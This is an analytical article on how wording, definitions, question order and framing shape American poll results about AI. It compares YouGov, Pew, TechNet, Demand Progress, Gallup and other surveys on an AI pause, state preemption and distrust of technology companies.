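A general question about AI also leaves people to decide which of its uses to weigh most heavily. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. If an earlier question or recent news has reminded people of one of these areas, it could easily affect their answer to the general question.

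### Experiments on a pause in AI development

The comparisons above mostly involve different samples, dates or subjects, so we can't be sure how much of each difference is due to wording. Split-sample experiments avoid this problem. The best-known ones on AI are from 2023 or earlier, so their percentages are out of date, but they show how sensitive answers were to wording at the time.

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of some large AI systems. YouGov described the letter to Americans, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported a six-month pause. This wording gave only one side of the argument. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people in April and gave each of them one of three versions at random:

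- The plain version just asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It got 57% support and 22% opposition.
- The original version, with the letter and its warning, got 61% support and 19% opposition.
- The balanced version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits. It got 60% support and 20% opposition.

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. It is reasonable to conclude that wording had no large effect, but each version went to only about 330 people, so a difference of less than about seven points could easily have been chance. Support for the original wording was eight points lower in the second poll than in the first, which is twice the difference that rewording made. The first poll was closer to the publication of the letter, and the two polls asked their questions in a different order.

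Only the plain version doesn't mention technology leaders. In the other two, the call for restraint comes from people in the industry, so trust or distrust of them may have affected the answers. The test can't separate that effect from the effect of the warning.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, repeated the question that April with 2,444 American adults. Its version referred only to "some" technology leaders, mentioned that others disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's three versions. So the neutral option accounts for part of the drop but probably not all of it.

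Answers can change much more when pollsters describe AI differently. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. Three months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found only 9% expecting more good, 41% expecting more harm and 46% expecting equal amounts. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile. Monmouth had also offered fewer answer options between good and harm, which may have pushed people into the middle.

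We shouldn't attribute all of that to the description of AI, because the two polls also disagreed when their wording was nearly the same. In the Monmouth poll, 55% favored having a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, compared with 70% in the Rethink Priorities poll. That 15-point gap is larger than any difference in YouGov's experiment. Rethink Priorities' respondents were also more optimistic about AI than Monmouth's, even though more of them wanted it regulated, so fear of the technology can't be the only reason to want rules.

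### Experiments on terms and definitions

In *General attitudes toward AI* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe tested what Americans understood by four terms (AI, automation, machine learning and robotics). They randomly gave each respondent one term and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Among respondents given "AI", majorities picked virtual assistants (63%), social robots (64%) and driverless cars (56%), but most didn't think Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations used AI.

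This experiment measured what people thought the terms covered, not how they felt about them. Its main lesson is that the meaning of a survey question can change over time even if the wording stays the same. People thought of robots and voice assistants when Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI, whereas most of Second Raven's respondents thought of chatbots. The jump in concern that Pew found between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, could partly reflect a change in what "AI" meant to people.

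Zhang and Dafoe also ran a test closer to an attitude question. Each respondent saw a statement that either AI, robots, or both require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed, and the differences between the three versions were too small to distinguish from zero. But the statement is so mild that hardly anyone would reject it, whatever technology it named, and only 6% disagreed. A more divisive statement would have had a better chance of showing an effect.

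Pollsters often define AI before they ask about it, and their definitions vary. Pew describes AI as technology designed to learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. Quinnipiac adds that it makes decisions. Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that AI can act "without explicit human instructions". None of these definitions mentions who builds AI, and Zhang and Dafoe's makes it sound rather independent of its makers.

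The most detailed tests of definitions are in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues. FrameWorks wanted messages that would build support for regulating AI. The report came out in 2026, but its main survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023. In a pilot, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. All the definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that it lacks human awareness or consciousness. Afterward people understood AI better on average, and 21% reported that their understanding had changed. Everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group, and part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

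FrameWorks Institute reports that people in focus groups and interviews who had feared that AI could take over society seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious. If this holds up in a survey, one clause can have a large effect on a belief about AI itself. FrameWorks compared definitions with no message in larger experiments, but it published no figures for the effect of definitions alone. Longer explanations of how people design, test and use AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6% compared with the control group.

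Such a definition might also make people less afraid of AI but more suspicious of the company behind it, because someone who stops thinking of AI as an independent being may start asking who is in charge of it. They could then give the same answer as before to a question about AI in general, but for a different reason. FrameWorks' research suggests that this shift isn't automatic, since people tended to blame harm from AI on whoever misused it, rather than on the technology or the companies behind it.

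### Swapping "AI" for "AI companies"

None of these experiments replaced "AI" with "AI companies" or "Big Tech" in an otherwise identical question. FrameWorks came closest by testing one message that blamed "the wealthy and powerful" for rigging the system through technologies like AI, and another that blamed big corporations. But both messages were long arguments rather than survey questions, they differed in more than whom they blamed, and FrameWorks published no results for either.

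Ipsos asked whether people trusted artificial intelligence not to discriminate against any group, and then asked the same about people in almost identical wording. Among Americans, 37% trusted AI and 51% didn't, while 33% trusted people and 58% didn't. The same respondents answered both questions, so some may have compared the two. Ipsos could easily have added a third version about AI companies.

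Ipsos asked Americans whether they trusted companies that use AI to keep their personal data protected, and they said no by 58% to 33%. Opinion on AI products was much more evenly split, at 42% to 41%. The difference might mean that people like the technology better than the firms, or it might reflect concern about privacy, which only the question about companies mentioned and which is the area where Annenberg found Americans most pessimistic about AI.

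Pew instead asked roughly 1,500 respondents who had rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. Only 2% wrote that they distrusted tech companies. Far more mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections (27%), false or inaccurate information (18%) or a lack of human control over AI (17%).

This is some of the best evidence that fear of AI is more than distrust of the companies that make it. The 2% is probably too low, though. Pew asked for a single reason, 16% gave none, and some people who worried about a lack of control may have been thinking of companies that nobody controls. The question also asked about the risks of AI, so people wrote about AI. If Pew had asked why they thought AI companies were risky, many of them would presumably have written about the companies.

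## How can framing and question order reverse a majority?

In late November 2025, two American polls found opposite majorities on who should regulate AI. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a network of technology executives that favors a single national policy, found that 71% of registered voters preferred such a policy and 29% preferred to have each of the 50 states set its own. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 52% of likely voters thought states should be free to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they should not. TechNet's interviews ended on November 24, the day Demand Progress's began, so a change in public opinion can't explain the difference.

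The wording of the two questions is one likely reason, but earlier questions can also change people's answers because they are still fresh in mind. This is called an order effect. The polls also reminded people of different things, such as competition with China or the influence of technology companies. A question or its introduction can change answers by bringing such considerations to mind, which is called a framing effect.

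### How an earlier question affects a later one

Some order effects happen because an earlier question makes an idea easier to recall. Pew Research Center's *Question order* explains that Pew usually puts open-ended questions near the start of a survey, because people who have just answered related multiple-choice questions tend to repeat ideas from them. If Pew had first asked people to rate technology companies, more than 2% might well have named distrust of those companies as their main reason for seeing AI as risky.

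An earlier question can also give people a point of comparison. In January 1995, CBS News found that 20% of Americans had a favorable opinion of Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate. A month later, 40% did. Frankovic, in *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results*, attributes the jump to the preceding questions, which were about President Clinton in January and, in February, about Pat Buchanan, a conservative commentator whom only 10% viewed favorably. Dole's unfavorable rating hardly changed (21% and then 23%), so the comparison with Buchanan seems to have mainly affected people who had no firm opinion of Dole. CBS had not randomized the question order, however, so some of the change may have been real.

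A comparison of this kind can reverse a majority. In an experiment published in 1981, Howard Schuman, Stanley Presser and Jacob Ludwig asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes, but only 48% did when it followed a question about a baby likely to have a serious defect. Not wanting more children presumably seemed a weaker reason to people who had just considered a stronger one.

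People also try to give consistent answers. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let in Communist reporters from other countries to report the news as they saw it. Only 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let in American reporters. Most people wanted access for American reporters, and then found it hard to refuse the same to the other side. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect, with support rising from 55% to 75%. Support for giving American reporters access also fell from 82% to 64% when the question about Communist reporters came first. It isn't obvious which order better measures what people really think.

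The direction of an order effect is hard to predict. David Moore described two Gallup experiments from the 1990s that asked whether politicians were honest. In one, 50% said Bill Clinton was honest and 68% said Al Gore was when each man was asked about first, a gap of 18 points. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank to three points. In the other experiment, which asked about the Republicans Bob Dole and Newt Gingrich, the gap grew from 19 points when each came first to 31 when each came second.

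*Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) examines whether an order effect may also depend on how a person answered the earlier question. The effect on answers about Communist reporters should occur mostly among people who had supported access for American reporters, because the others had not committed themselves to a principle. Similarly, a question about trust in AI companies might change later answers only among people who distrust those companies.

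Most order effects probably don't last through a whole questionnaire. *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys* reports experiments in two privacy surveys. In both, four out of five changes in question order affected answers to the questions involved, but the changes did not affect later attitude questions. This suggests that we should look first at what comes just before a question, and then at how the survey opened.

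Researchers have published very few question-order experiments on AI, and apparently none that vary whether questions about AI companies come before or after questions about the technology. The closest work is on related subjects, such as privacy or science. Mackey, Rios and colleagues (2024), for example, tested whether asking about science before religion or the paranormal affects attitudes to science. Question order may partly explain why support for a pause fell eight points between YouGov's two polls in 2023, but YouGov did not test this.

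Academic surveys on AI often leave out information that readers would need to look for framing and question-order effects. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that they disclosed their methods inconsistently. In 38 of them, the researchers had not used feedback from participants when designing the survey. Such feedback can reveal that people understand a question differently than the researchers intended.

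### TechNet's poll and Demand Progress's poll

Both November polls were about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected that provision 99 to 1. By November, Republican leaders were considering adding a similar measure to the annual military spending bill.

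TechNet and Demand Progress have both published their questions in running order, so we can compare what their respondents saw.

| | TechNet | Demand Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,978 registered voters, online | 2,257 likely voters, online |
| First questions about AI | Confidence with AI tools, optimism about them, how often people use them | Trust in AI developers on safety, influence of large technology companies |
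| Question just before | Concern that other countries are moving faster on AI | Whether developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards |
| Choice offered | One national "development policy", or 50 states "mandating their own" | States should, or should not, be free to make their own AI laws |
| "Not sure" option | No | Yes |
| Result | 71% national, 29% states | 52% for state laws, 35% against, 12% not sure |

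The most important difference is probably the choices each poll offered. TechNet made people choose between one national policy and 50 state policies, "even if neither is exactly right". This left out the option of Congress setting a minimum standard and states adding their own rules. Demand Progress offered that option later in its survey, and 53% chose it, compared with 34% who wanted a single national standard that states could not add to. In TechNet's poll, people who wanted both federal and state rules had to pick one, and many presumably chose the national policy because 50 separate policies with no federal one sounds chaotic.

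TechNet's respondents seemed open to a mix of national and state rules. In a later question, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". That makes it hard to read the 71% as opposition to state laws.

The two main results are compatible. If both samples represent the same electorate, at least 23% of voters would choose a national policy in TechNet's poll and also support state laws in Demand Progress's, because 71% and 52% add up to 123%. These voters wouldn't need to change their minds between the polls, since they could want a federal law that leaves room for state ones.

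TechNet also asked about "development" policy, while Demand Progress asked about laws regulating AI. Someone might want Congress to set the rules for building AI models but want states to decide how schools, landlords or employers can use them. Some respondents may have taken a "development policy" to mean a plan for promoting AI.

Removing the "not sure" option from Demand Progress's poll could have narrowed its majority for state laws but not reversed it. Even if everyone who was unsure had opposed those laws, the result would have been 52% for and 47% against. TechNet's poll had no such option, which makes its result look firmer than it is, because people with no opinion had to pick a side.

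### China, state bills and technology companies

TechNet asked respondents about foreign competition before asking them to choose between national and state policies. After the questions about AI tools, respondents said who they thought was leading the AI race. Then 69% said it was concerning that adversaries like China could be winning. The same share agreed that a single national standard was important, and 13% disagreed. That statement included reasons for having a standard, such as keeping the country globally competitive. One more question, about other countries moving faster, came before the choice between national and state policies.

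The earlier questions could have affected the 71% by reminding people of competition with China and by making those who had just agreed that a national standard was important want to be consistent. But many of them would probably have chosen a national policy anyway, and there was no comparison group that skipped these questions.

TechNet's survey first found 71% support for a national policy. The next question reminded respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and linked those bills to the difficulty of beating China, so the reminder can't have influenced the 71%. Respondents then rated statements in favor of national rules and answered questions about jobs and startups. Near the end of the survey, TechNet offered the same choice again "after learning more", and support for a national policy rose to 75%.

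All those arguments therefore produced a net change of only four points. People may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent, and they had already heard about China when they gave it, so we can't tell how they would have answered without any arguments. Still, the small change suggests that the talk of 1,000 bills had less effect than we might expect from its place in the questionnaire.

The press release from TechNet (2025) reports that 75% of Americans want a single national AI policy, but omits the 71% figure from before respondents were given the arguments. It also reports that 68% of voters think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which even a strong supporter of state AI laws might agree a state shouldn't set.

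Demand Progress began its survey with questions about technology companies. In the first, 70% did not trust the companies developing AI to give safety enough priority, and in the second, 78% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. After questions on whether government would regulate AI and business too much or too little, 86% said that developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards. The next question was about state laws, which it introduced by describing a bill in Congress that would prevent them.

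Someone who has just complained about companies' influence may see such a bill as a favor to those companies. If so, part of the 52% reflects distrust of AI developers that the questionnaire turned into support for state laws. But the opening questions came some way earlier, and the question immediately before this one was about national standards. That question could have made people want more regulation of every kind, or reminded them that Congress could regulate AI instead of the states. We can't tell from the published results which effect was stronger.

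How a poll opens seems to depend more on the client than on the polling company. Morning Consult, which ran TechNet's poll, ran another in December for the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign critical of Big Tech. That poll, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), starts with the harms that AI might do. In the first two items, 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63% that it would expose young people to harmful content online.

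Republicans appear to have changed sides within Demand Progress's poll. On the first question about state laws, 47% thought states should be free to make their own and 41% thought they should not. When a later question asked them to choose between types of federal standard, 46% preferred one that states could not add to and only 38% preferred one that let states go further. The new options may have changed their minds, but party loyalty could also explain the shift, because Demand Progress had asked three questions in between that described preemption as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed. Only 1,529 respondents remained for the later question, and they may have differed from those who had left.

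The same problem affects the comparison between the two polls. Opposition to separate state rules was 71% in one and 35% in the other, a gap of 36 points. The choices on offer could account for 25 of those points and the earlier questions for 11, or the reverse, and the published results would be the same. The two effects might not simply add together either, because the questions about China could matter a lot to people who dislike both of TechNet's options and very little to people who like one of them.

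### What other polls on state laws add

Other polls can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for either, but they make some explanations more plausible than others. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reports that 59% of 1,022 voters surveyed by Echelon Insights opposed the ten-year ban. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, was campaigning against the ban. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose scholars had also criticized the ban, commissioned polls from YouGov. Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) gives the wording of the June question, which simply asked whether people supported or opposed federal legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years".

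| Poll | Question | For state laws or against blocking them | Other side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% | Not given | Not given |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year ban | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Ban in a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states should be free to make AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
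| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 29% | 71% | Not offered |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Whether federal or state governments should take the lead | 15% | 52% | 33% |

State laws have majority support in the first four rows, where the question is whether to take a power away from the states. In the last two, people have to choose between levels of government, and far more choose the federal government. This pattern holds across different pollsters and dates, so the choice offered seems to matter more than anything particular to TechNet or Demand Progress.

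Annenberg was not campaigning for either side, and its question didn't mention China. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 78% chose the federal government (52% out of 67%), compared with 71% in TechNet's poll. So TechNet probably didn't need its questions about China to get a large majority for national rules over state ones. However, a third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure, and letting the federal government take the lead doesn't mean preventing states from acting.

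Demand Progress would probably also have found a majority without its opening questions. The Institute for Family Studies asked a plain question and found slightly more support for the states and far less for blocking them. In its June poll, 75% of those who took a side opposed the ban. In Demand Progress's poll, 60% of those who took a side wanted states to be free to make AI laws. If opening with distrust of technology companies had been the main cause of Demand Progress's majority, we'd expect that majority to be larger than the Institute's.

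Common Sense Media's poll shows how much a sympathetic argument can increase agreement. In the poll, 59% of voters opposed the ten-year ban, but 81% agreed with a statement that called advances in AI exciting but risky and concluded that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the 81%, as may the phrase "sit on the sidelines", which makes the ban sound silly. In the same poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option missing from TechNet's question.

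People will often agree with opposing arguments. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI is "operating to install a rich and powerful elite" and works against working people drew 44% agreement. But 38% agreed with Sam Altman that AI's gains to quality of life would be enormous, while 18% disagreed. Even the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing our civilization has created drew slightly more agreement (32%) than disagreement (31%). By choosing just one of these statements, a pollster could report that more Americans agree than disagree with almost any view of AI.

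Hawley's statement is also a mixed item. Someone might agree because they expect AI to destroy jobs, because they resent the billionaires who own it, or both. Randomizing the order of the statements doesn't separate these reasons.

In a separate question, Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home. They also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral toward candidates who wanted to limit state AI regulation (preemption), although Trump voters had opposed preemption by 43% to 25% in the institute's November poll. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the states Trump won most easily, but Republican voters in Democratic states tended to favor candidates who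 supported it.

People may judge a policy differently when a candidate of their own party supports it. The positions were also worded differently, and "limiting" state regulation sounds milder than blocking it. Toscano and Stone caution against taking too literally what voters say about changing their votes.

### Experiments on framing

Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of framing. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran one with 2,142 Americans from an online platform. One group read nothing. A second read that AI could cut the energy use of American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% when combined with other measures. A third read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.

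All of them then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who had read nothing gave it an average of 8.5. The favorable paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points, and the unfavorable paragraph lowered it by 29.4, to about −21.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less. It averaged 41.7 on the same scale among people who had read nothing. The unfavorable text raised it by 5.4 points and the favorable text lowered it by 4.2, but only the increase was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that increase and so used a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, it would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

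The two texts therefore left people about 50 points apart on what AI does to the environment, but only about 10 points apart on regulation. This suggests that most support for regulating AI companies doesn't depend on beliefs about AI and the environment. It might come from distrust of the companies, other worries about AI, or a general liking for environmental rules. But the comparison is a little unfair, since participants had just read an answer to the environmental question and nothing about regulation. The texts also weren't exact opposites, because the favorable one was about buildings and the unfavorable one was about AI in general.

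Another experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, found a similar pattern with a broader range of arguments. In May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, or a short definition of AI, and then answered questions on seven-point scales. The article about risks lowered expectations of AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive but did not reduce support for regulation.

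These changes are comparable in size to those in the environmental experiment. The article about risks moved expectations by 13% of the scale's length and support for regulation by 3.5%. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the unfavorable text moved the two answers by 15% and 3%. Support for regulation may have changed less because many people already wanted it and had little room to want it more. A weakness of the 2024 experiment is that the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no equivalent test for the group without one, so the people who remained in the article groups may have been more careful readers.

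Neither experiment changed whether people blamed the technology or the companies. Brodeur and colleagues did attribute their texts to either a scientist or a news outlet, but the choice of source made almost no difference to the answers. Neither source was selling AI, though, and people who ignore the difference between a scientist and a journalist might still react strongly to the same claim from an AI company.

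The texts in both experiments were also longer than most introductions to poll questions. A 2021 study by Bingaman and colleagues tested single-sentence introductions, and neither reversed the majority. Support for developing AI was 58% with no introduction, 59% among people who read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could spell the end of humanity. However, the study was done before ChatGPT, when many respondents had little experience of AI to weigh against the warning.

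## Is the wish to regulate AI just a dislike of big business?

If Americans wanted AI regulated only because they dislike big companies, they should also want more regulation of business in general. In November 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, then asked them the same question about business.

On AI, 68% of respondents feared too little regulation and 21% feared too much. They were almost evenly split on regulating business, with 44% fearing too little and 45% too much. The table shows how these views varied by party.

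| Group | Feared too little regulation of AI | Feared too little regulation of business | Smallest possible share who feared it only for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Democrats | 71% | 65% | 6% |
| Independents | 71% | 47% | 24% |
| Republicans | 62% | 25% | 37% |

The last column is the share worried about too little regulation of AI minus the share worried about too little regulation of business. Among Republicans, those shares were 62% and 25%. Even if everyone worried about lax rules for business was also worried about lax rules for AI, at least 37% of Republicans were worried only about AI, or about six in ten of those worried about AI.

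In the Demand Progress poll, 62% of Republicans feared too little regulation of AI, and 61% feared too much regulation of business. Since these shares add up to 123%, at least 23% of Republicans must have had both fears. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 38%.

A general wish to regulate business therefore can't explain most Republican support for regulating AI. It could explain nearly all of the Democratic support, because almost all the Democrats who feared too little regulation of AI could also have feared too little regulation of business. But the parties were 40 points apart on business and only nine points apart on AI, which would be odd if one attitude produced both answers.

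People can want less regulation without liking big companies, though. A Republican might distrust big business but distrust government even more. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, only 31% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, while 48% had some and 20% had very little or none. If both polls represent the same Republicans, at least 41% of them feared too little regulation of AI while having at least some confidence in big business. Having some confidence may be only weak approval, but it isn't the hostility they would need to have for the claim to be true.

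### How far to trust the comparison

Demand Progress, which campaigns on AI policy, asked its opening questions about technology companies just before these two items. Those opening questions may have made people worry more about AI in particular. People who had just answered about AI may also have left it out when they thought about business "in general".

Another problem is that the published questionnaire lists "not enough" first for AI and second for business, so a tendency to pick the first answer would exaggerate the contrast between the two items. To create the whole 37-point difference among Republicans, this tendency would have to add 18 or 19 points to the first answer in each item. That seems too much for a choice between two short statements. Demand Progress may also have rotated the answers on screen, in which case the printed order doesn't matter.

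Neither item had a middle option, so people who were content with current rules had to pick a side or say they weren't sure. Gallup's yearly question about regulation of business lets people call the current amount about right. In 2024, 42% said there was too much, 28% about right and 27% too little, according to Hiester's *Gallup: No strong majority favors government deregulation of business*. By contrast, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. This 38-point gap is wider than the 24-point gap in Demand Progress's poll, although the change of president between the Gallup and Annenberg surveys may have affected the answers.

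### AI among other industries

YouGov made a broader comparison in March 2026, asking 1,116 American adults whether various industries should have more or less regulation (*Industry Regulation*, 2026). Each person rated 25 industries chosen at random from a list of 45. AI came top, with 79% wanting more regulation, including 59% who wanted much more. The table shows the share who wanted somewhat or much more regulation for AI and six other industries.

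| Industry | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 79% | 86% | 77% |
| Social media | 69% | 76% | 61% |
| Firearms | 57% | 81% | 38% |
| Oil and gas | 56% | 74% | 40% |
| Pornography | 55% | 48% | 69% |
| Technology | 53% | 60% | 45% |
| News media | 46% | 38% | 60% |

The most useful comparison is between support for regulating AI and support for regulating technology. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are technology companies that also build AI, so disliking them should raise support for both. But support for regulating technology was 26 points lower than for AI, and 32 points lower among Republicans. Support was lower still for regulating internet services (42%) and consumer electronics (37%).

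YouGov found the same nine-point difference between the parties on AI as Demand Progress's poll, even though it asked different questions and wasn't campaigning on the issue. But YouGov also asked 73 other questions that it doesn't report with these results, so an earlier question may have brought AI to mind.

AI's position may reflect how few rules of its own it has compared with banking or medicine, more than fear or distrust. The question was about changing the amount of regulation, so someone who wanted the same degree of oversight for every industry would ask for much more regulation of AI and perhaps no more for banks. Cryptocurrency, another new industry, had the second-highest share of people wanting much more regulation (44%). This explanation also counts against the idea that people only want to punish big business, since someone who wants equal oversight treats AI companies like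 any others.

Republicans wanted more regulation of pornography and of the news media. They presumably object to pornography because of the product, and to the news media largely because of the people who run it. Their support for regulating AI could come from either kind of objection. Comparing industries can therefore rule out general distrust of business as the whole explanation, but it can't separate distrust of AI developers from beliefs about AI itself.

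### Distrust as a "key predictor"

A University of Southern California survey seems to support distrust of technology companies as an explanation for wanting AI regulation. In October 2026, 76% of 2,980 Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 71% did not trust big tech companies "at all" to act in society's best interest on data centers. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin's article on the survey, calls this distrust "one key predictor of wanting regulation".

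The 71% shows that distrust is common, but not that people who distrust the companies are more likely than others to want regulation. The article doesn't include a breakdown of one answer by the other, or a statistical model, and the two totals are compatible with very different relationships:

| Share holding both views | Support for more AI regulation among people with no trust in big tech | Support among everyone else |
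|---|---|---|
| 47%, the minimum | 66% | 100% |
| 54%, if the views are unrelated | 76% | 76% |
| 71%, the maximum | 100% | 17% |

Distrust would predict less support for regulation if 47% held both views, and would predict support almost perfectly if 71% did. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin may well have checked this, and a positive relationship is more plausible than a negative one. But readers would need the breakdown, or better, a regression that also includes perceived risk, to know how much distrust matters.

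The trust question was also about data centers. A person might expect Amazon to use too much of the local water supply but have no opinion on whether its AI models are safe. The 78% who said the government was doing too little about data centers might therefore be a closer match for the 71%.

USC found that 59% did not trust the national government at all on data centers either. So at least 35% of respondents wanted the government to do more about AI but had no trust in the national government on data centers. They don't seem to see government as the public's protector against business. Some may distrust institutions in general, while others may fear AI enough to accept help from a regulator they don't trust.

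Support for regulation didn't depend much on whether people used AI. It was 73% among daily users and 76% among people who never used it, and highest, at 84%, among those who used it less than monthly. Daily users were somewhat less negative about big tech, but most of them didn't trust it either. They keep using the companies' products, so their answers can't come from a simple refusal to deal with the industry.

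### Which companies people have in mind

Distrust of "AI companies" may really be an older opinion of Google or Facebook. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of, and found that many didn't know the newer ones by name (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026).

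At least 92% of respondents had heard of each of the five older giants: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Seventy-four percent had heard of OpenAI, 54% of the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 15% of Elon Musk's xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up, so not many people were ticking names carelessly.

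When a pollster asks about the companies developing AI, then, the roughly half of voters who don't know Anthropic by name may think of Google or Meta, which do develop AI, or of whoever makes ChatGPT. Their answers will therefore partly reflect opinions they formed about search engines, online shopping and social media. This is a reason to expect distrust of AI developers to overlap with distrust of technology companies in general, even if people have separate views of AI itself.

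Alvarez and colleagues also found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with no education beyond high school. Voters aged 18 to 30 were more aware of OpenAI and DeepSeek than those over 65, but less aware of the older, larger tech companies. A student and a retiree may therefore think of different companies when a survey asks about "AI companies".

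Americans seem to separate the industry from its largest companies. In Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, from August 2025, 59% had a positive view of the computer industry, compared with an average of 38% across 25 sectors. Only farming ranked higher. But in Gallup's June 2026 poll, only 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, which put them 12th of 17 institutions. Having a positive view is easier than having a lot of confidence, so the rankings are a better comparison than the percentages. Perhaps "computer industry" makes people think of products such as their laptops, while "large technology companies" makes them think of executives such as Mark Zuckerberg.

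Opinion of technology companies has also moved separately from opinion of big business. Gallup found that confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026, while confidence in big business fell only from 19% to 17%. Half of the 12-point drop for technology companies had happened by June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Their lead over big business shrank from 13 points to three, which is within the margin of error, so Americans now rate the two about equally badly. But the people who lack confidence in technology companies need not be the same people who lack confidence in big business.

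People who know the AI companies don't rate them all alike. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies. The two companies make similar products, so a company's reputation among these respondents must depend on more than its technology.

Anthropic's high rank doesn't mean that most Americans trust it. In the Harris Poll (2026), only people at least somewhat familiar with a company could rate it, which for Anthropic probably leaves out more than half the public. Each score also combines six aspects of reputation, so it doesn't measure trust on safety either.

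### How the parties changed places

Technology companies used to have better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans, but the Harris Poll found that this has reversed since 2024. According to Axios, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was only one point. Axios notes that Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. About 325 people rated each company, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

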